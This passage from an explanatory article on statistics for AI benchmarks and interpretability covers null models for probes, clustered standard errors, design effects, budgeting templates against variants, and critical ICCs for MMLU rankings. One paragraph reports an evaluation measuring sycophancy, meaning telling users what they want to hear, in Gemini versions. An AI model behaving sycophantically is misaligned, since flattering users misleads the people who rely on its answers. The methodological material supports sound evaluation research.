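- **Locations of places.** A probe on the input embeddings of Pythia-160M, before any layer had processed them, already explained about 45% of the variance in coordinates. After random layers, the figure fell to about 38%. The trained model's last layers did clearly better than that.

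BERT's layers may still contain information about sentiment or grammar despite these results. Much of that information is already in the words, and random layers preserve it. Comparing BERT with the null model distinguishes this information from what the network computes.

More data wouldn't solve this problem, since it would only make us more certain that a probe on a random network does better than guessing. The paper distinguishes estimation error, which includes sampling noise, from explanations that fit badly, several explanations that fit equally well, and measurements that don't match the claim. Effective sample size affects only estimation error.

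Yen's study shows the difference between a confidence interval and a null distribution. One test compared 108 claims in which the model had restored the true year of an event with 62 in which it had copied a false one. The probe's AUROC at layer 28 was 0.98, with a confidence interval from 0.96 to 0.99, but 95% of random directions at that layer had AUROCs between 0.09 and 0.91. Sampling noise alone would give a range of about 0.41 to 0.59 for this many independent claims, so many random directions really do separate the two sets. After correction for testing 21 layers, the probe beat random directions only at layer 28, and only under two of Yen's three ways of drawing them.

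A null model also has to match the real one in properties that affect the result, such as size. Mahale compared the circuits from the search with random sets of edges. Overall, statements derived from the random sets disagreed less often (67.7% of the time, versus 73.2% for the real circuits). But random sets of 1,000 or more edges touch every component, so they always give the same statement. When the comparison was limited to circuits of the same size, statements from the real circuits disagreed less often (27.5% versus 42.3%).

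*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also replies to several opposing views. One is that better methods will fix these failures without a new statistical framework. The paper answers that many fixes so far, such as random baselines and cross-validation, are statistical remedies that researchers adopted case by case. Some researchers hold that a network implements one particular algorithm, which they need to find. The paper doesn't deny this, but points out that the evidence must then be able to distinguish that algorithm from others. Others would choose the simplest explanation, but this doesn't help in the example with components A and B, where two circuits are equally simple. Others argue that explanations need only be useful in practice. The paper replies that a test of usefulness can also produce false positives if it has no null model or measure of uncertainty.

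The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. This is reasonable as long as researchers then test those hypotheses on new documents or templates, rather than on more examples from the ones that suggested them.

### The shortage of reanalyses

Independent researchers seem to have reanalyzed very few published interpretability findings using clustered standard errors, so there is no good estimate of how many findings would change. The nearest evidence comes from researchers who analyzed their own data with and without clustering. Clustering left Yen's interval unchanged and moved one of Nadaf's p-values across the 5% threshold. The change in Bayram's results was much larger, but it mainly reflects differences between layers.

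*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an evaluation of model behaviour, comes closer to a full reanalysis. It measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in eight versions of Gemini. Its main tests treated 8,830 responses as independent, although they came from only 350 prompts. The researchers calculated an ICC of 0.171, a design effect of 5.15 and an effective sample size of about 1,716, and warned that the published intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. That factor applies to the average for all responses, not to the differences between three generations of Gemini, which are paired by prompt. Those differences remained highly significant in a test that compared the generations prompt by prompt.

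Some interpretability effects are too large for clustering to matter much. When Bayram disabled the 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2-7B, the model's accuracy at finding a passphrase hidden in a long text fell from 100% to zero. Disabling 87 random heads had no effect. This result holds whether the 150 test prompts amount to 150 independent prompts or 20. But every prompt asked for a passphrase in the same words, so the test can't show whether the heads matter as much for other kinds of retrieval.

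## Planning a study and judging a published one

New clusters usually add more information than new items in existing clusters, but they take more work. A researcher may need an hour to write and check a question template, while a program can fill it with new names and numbers immediately, so each extra variant only requires running the models again. The best number of variants per template depends on how much work a new template takes, how much compute a new variant takes, and the ICC.

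### Spending a fixed budget

Let C be the cost of creating a cluster, c the cost of each item in it, and B the budget. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from an international network for AI evaluation, advises choosing numbers of items and trials that balance statistical power against cost. For clustered items, the best balance follows from the variance of the mean:

1. G clusters of m items cost G(C + mc), so the budget pays for G = B/(C + mc) clusters.
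2. The variance of the mean is (σ²/Gm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ], which equals (σ²/G) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m].
3. Substituting for G gives (σ²/B) × (C + mc) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]. When this is multiplied out, only two terms inside the product depend on m: mcρ, which grows with m, and C(1 − ρ)/m, which shrinks.
4. The product of those two terms is the same for every m, so their sum is smallest when they are equal.

Setting them equal gives

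best m = √[(C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

If a template costs ten times as much as an item and ρ is 0.3, the best number of variants per template is √(10 × 0.7/0.3) = 4.8, or about five. At these prices, the benchmark of 50 templates with 20 variants each costs as much as 1,500 items. The table shows other ways to spend the same amount, again with 70% accuracy.

| Variants per template | Templates | Items | Effective sample size | Standard error (points) |
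|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 | 136 | 136 | 3.93 |
| 2 | 125 | 250 | 192 | 3.30 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 227 | 3.04 |
| 10 | 75 | 750 | 203 | 3.22 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 149 | 3.75 |
| 50 | 25 | 1,250 | 80 | 5.14 |

The design with the most items is the least precise. But the number of variants doesn't have to be exact, since anything from three to eight gives a standard error within 3% of the minimum. A wrong guess at ρ also makes little difference. If ρ is really 0.1, the best number of variants is nine or ten, but using five raises the standard error by only 5%.

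The formula also covers repeated runs, with each task as a cluster. Zhou and colleagues found a median ICC of 0.744 for programming problems. At that ICC, running every problem twice is better value than adding problems only if preparing a new problem costs more than about six runs.

When a benchmark already exists, using another cluster adds no cost of its own, so the formula gives the smallest possible m, one item per cluster. DROP's 9,622 questions have an effective sample size of about 1,040. Running one question per passage would give 588 independent observations from 6% of the questions, while 588 questions drawn at random would have an effective sample size of only about 390. Averaging one question per passage weights passages equally, however, so the result may differ slightly from the usual score.

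### How many clusters a comparison needs

To compare two models, a researcher has to choose the smallest difference worth detecting, δ. Miller gives a sample-size formula for independent questions and a version for clustered ones. With equal clusters, a 5% significance level and 80% power, the required number of clusters is

G = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ_D² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ_D]/(mδ²),

where σ_D² is the variance of the paired differences and ρ_D is their ICC. Suppose two models get different results on 10% of items, so that σ_D² is about 0.10, and ρ_D is also 0.10. The table gives the requirements for detecting a 3-point difference, with the same costs as before.

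| Variants per template | Templates needed | Items | Cost, in items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 872 | 872 | 9,592 |
| 5 | 244 | 1,220 | 3,660 |
| 10 | 166 | 1,660 | 3,320 |
| 20 | 127 | 2,540 | 3,810 |
| 100 | 95 | 9,500 | 10,450 |

Ten variants are now best because the difference has a lower ICC than the scores. The study needs at least 88 templates, however many variants it uses.

Miller suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions. That figure comes from a worked example in which detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 independent questions. Correcting the arithmetic error in the variance lowers the number to 727. But the example assumes that scores contain no answer noise. If each model gives one right-or-wrong answer per question, the same calculation requires about 3,600 questions, before allowing for clustering.

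### Getting a first value for the ICC

Researchers can estimate ρ from a pilot study if it includes several items from each cluster. Miller recommends drawing whole clusters, because a sample with one item from each contains no information about correlation within them. To plan a comparison of two models, researchers have to run both in the pilot and estimate the ICC of the differences between their scores.

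Small pilots are imprecise. For normally distributed scores, the standard error of an estimated ICC is approximately

(1 − ρ) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] × √{2/[m(m − 1)(G − 1)]}.

With 20 templates, five variants of each and a true ρ of 0.3, the standard error of the estimated ρ is 0.11, so the estimate could easily be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. This uncertainty hardly affects the choice of m but greatly affects the number of templates needed. With five variants each, the design effect is 1.4 at ρ = 0.1 and 3.0 at ρ = 0.5, so the higher value requires more than twice as many templates. Planning for a value near the top of the range is safer.

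Without a pilot, the researcher can borrow an ICC from a benchmark with similar groupings. The ICCs of single-model scores on reading benchmarks range from about 0.1 for RACE-H to 0.5 for DROP, so a borrowed value is at best a rough guide. The ICC of the difference between two models' scores may be well outside that range.

### The critical design effect

Someone reading a paper that reports only a naive analysis can turn the calculation around and ask how much clustering would overturn the result. If the difference is z naive standard errors from zero, it is z/√(design effect) correct standard errors from zero. It therefore loses significance at the 5% level when the design effect exceeds

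critical design effect = (z/1.96)².

For clusters of equal size m, the corresponding critical ICC is (critical design effect − 1)/(m − 1). A result with z = 4 has a critical design effect of 4.2, which an ICC of only 0.17 would produce with 20 items per cluster.

| Naive z | Critical design effect | Critical ICC, 5 items per cluster | Critical ICC, 20 items per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
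| 3 | 2.3 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 9.4 | None | 0.44 |
| 10 | 26 | None | None |

"None" means that even perfectly correlated items would leave the result significant, because the design effect can't exceed m. With only ten clusters, the t multiplier of 2.26 lowers the critical design effect for z = 4 to 3.1.

### Nine models on MMLU

A 2026 reanalysis by Chandrahas suits this check because MMLU's 14,042 questions are labelled by subject, with 57 subjects in all, and only the overall accuracies were available. It uses the scores of nine models, all from 2024 or earlier, in the Llama 3 technical report. Chandrahas treated the questions as independent, compared all 36 pairs of models without matching their answers question by question, and corrected for multiple comparisons. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. The table gives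 the critical design effect for each of the other five, calculated without the multiple-comparison correction.

| Comparison | Gap (points) | Naive z, unpaired | Critical design effect | Critical ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B over GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.2 | 11.8 | 37 | 0.14 |
| Nemotron-4 340B over Mixtral 8x22B | 5.7 | 11.9 | 37 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3 405B over GPT-4 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 7.4 | 0.026 |
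| GPT-4o over Llama 3 405B | 1.8 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 0.019 |
| GPT-4 over Llama 3 70B | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 0.009 |

These critical ICCs are approximate. A paired analysis would probably about double the values, since models tend to get the same questions wrong. But MMLU's subjects differ greatly in size, which lowers the critical ICCs.

For comparison, Kotawala found ICCs from about zero to 0.036 between neighbouring models on MMLU-Pro, also grouped by subject. The two gaps of about 6 points would hold even if the correlations were several times as strong. The overall accuracies aren't enough to tell whether the three smaller gaps would hold.

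Chandrahas calls three an upper bound on the number of non-significant gaps, because using a paired test could only lower it. That is reasonable if MMLU's subjects are strata, but if they are a sample of fields, accounting for clustering could make more gaps non-significant.

Each model's number of correct answers in each subject would be enough to settle the question, without item-level scores, because the clustered standard error depends only on cluster totals.

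### What a paper should report

Four pieces of information let a reader check a result instead of guessing:

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The number of clusters as well as items, and the cluster sizes if they are uneven | This limits how large the inflation can be and determines the t multiplier |
| The unit of resampling or clustering | The interval describes variation in that unit only |
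| The ICC of the reported quantity, or both standard errors | Readers can see how much the grouping mattered, and others can plan new studies |
| Item-level scores with cluster labels | Readers can pair the scores with another model's or try a different grouping |

The unit is often the hardest to work out. A blog post by the computer scientist Ian Arawjo, *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, quotes Anthropic's label for some recent results, "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". Taken literally, the label describes only the noise in repeated answers to a fixed list of problems. It also doesn't specify whether the bars are standard errors or confidence intervals. By contrast, *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) states that it resamples problems, and that its intervals therefore cover the choice of tasks but not the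 variation from new model calls on the same tasks.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) drew the audit data eight times and trained probes from eight random starting points on each draw, for 64 runs per setting. It computed intervals from the eight averages and noted that treating all 64 runs as independent would have made the intervals a median of 2.1 times narrower. Part of that factor comes from the larger t multiplier for eight observations. Without it, the ratio of standard errors is about 1.8, which implies a design effect of about 3 and an ICC of about 0.3. Reporting both analyses therefore gives anyone planning a similar audit an ICC they can use directly.

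Item-level records are easiest to keep while the evaluation is running. *RAMP* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, resamples images together with all their questions. It also stores the identity of every question and image, the exact prompts and the models' raw outputs, so others can repeat the paired analysis.

Papers should also label their error bars. Arawjo found that AI companies mostly plot one standard error on either side of the score. Such bars cover the true value only about 68% of the time, even when the standard error is correct. If they use a naive standard error and the correct one is three times as large, as on DROP, coverage falls to about 26%.

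### How common error bars are

The best survey, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), covers a slightly earlier period. It reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and the survey did not count how many of those allowed for clustering. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling to choose at least some of their items, so computing a standard error for most of them requires assuming what population the items represent.

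Anglin searched informally for psychology articles that used language models as classifiers and found that fewer than half reported any measure of uncertainty for the models' performance.

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, find that press releases and blog posts have replaced peer-reviewed papers as the main place where developers compare models. The closest thing to a survey of the error bars in these announcements is a blog post by Arawjo, who looked informally at a few organisations. Arawjo found that error bars have become more common, but came across only one example that used 95% confidence intervals, METR's time-horizon page.

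There seems to be no survey of the use of clustered standard errors in either field, or of error bars in interpretability papers. Some papers from 2026 do account for clustering. For example, *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) resamples whole court cases, papers and inquiries, keeping the results from every model and prompt with each one.

Official guidance has started to ask evaluators to disclose more about their results and methods. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, lists uncertainty and potential sources of error among what evaluators should report. NIST wants evaluators to disclose the assumptions behind their statistical analysis, which would include the assumption that items are independent.

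### The case against asking for more

Some results are large enough to stay significant despite clustering. With enough clusters of equal size m, this holds for any correlation within clusters if z/1.96 is larger than √m. One objection is therefore that clustering doesn't matter for many results. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), an interpretability paper, answers a checklist question about statistical significance by noting that all its error bars are much smaller than the effects. This can be a good answer, but a reader needs to know the cluster size to check it, and "much smaller" may not be enough when hundreds of observations share a source.

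A more serious objection is that sampling error may be the smaller problem. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 published results. They found 181 cases in which more than one organisation had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5%. (By a broader count of results from more than one party, only 7.2% differed by that much.)

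Their comparison doesn't account for sampling variation, but if both organisations used the same questions, the choice of questions can't explain such differences. On small benchmarks, noise in the answers could explain some of the differences. With accuracy near 50% and the median ICC from Zhou and colleagues' data, the difference between two single runs would have a standard error of 3.6 points on 100 questions and 1.1 points on 1,000. On large benchmarks, differences in prompts, settings or scoring are more likely causes. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the evaluation, such as the temperature.

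Errors in grading don't shrink with more clusters either. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows that significance tests on the raw scores of a language model judge produce too many false positives. If a judge favours longer answers, for example, it will favour the wordier of two equally good models on every cluster, and that preference will appear as a real difference even with clustered standard errors. For many measures of agreement between judge and humans, the risk of false positives was highest when agreement was "almost perfect", possibly because even a small bias is detectable when the judge makes little random error. Arawjo's remedy is prediction-powered inference, which estimates the judge's bias from a subset of answers graded by humans and corrects the full result.

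Other errors concern what the benchmark measures. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. Scores on it wouldn't predict how models handle larger numbers, however many AIME problems a researcher used. Contamination, where a model has seen the questions in training, can raise scores on every cluster. The only good protection is to keep the questions secret, as NIST does in a testing programme it announced in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

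Results from different studies can also depend on each other. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audits the data behind AI forecasts and finds that 52 of 71 quantitative results came from METR's time-horizon programme. Costa calculates that the results are as concentrated as if they came from 1.85 equally represented sources. That figure isn't an effective sample size, because nobody has measured how strongly errors within a source are correlated. But a flaw in METR's tasks could affect all 52 results, and clustering by task within each study wouldn't reveal it.

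These objections are good reasons not to spend the whole budget on reducing sampling error. Suppose a score has a bias of 5 points from an unsuitable prompt and a standard error of 3.75 points. Its typical total error is √(5² + 3.75²), or 6.25 points. Switching from 20 variants per template to five, at the same cost, lowers the total only to 5.9 points, while removing the bias lowers it to 3.75. A researcher here should test more prompts before writing more templates.

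The objections are much weaker against reporting clustered standard errors, which require only a column of cluster labels and no new data. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) treats sampling error and grading error separately. It tested AI agents several times on each of 41 questions and computed its intervals by resampling the questions. In one part of the test, nearly all the differences between AI developers were within sampling noise, so the paper gives no ranking. It also warns that the intervals leave out grading errors, which the researchers examined by reviewing disputed answers by hand.
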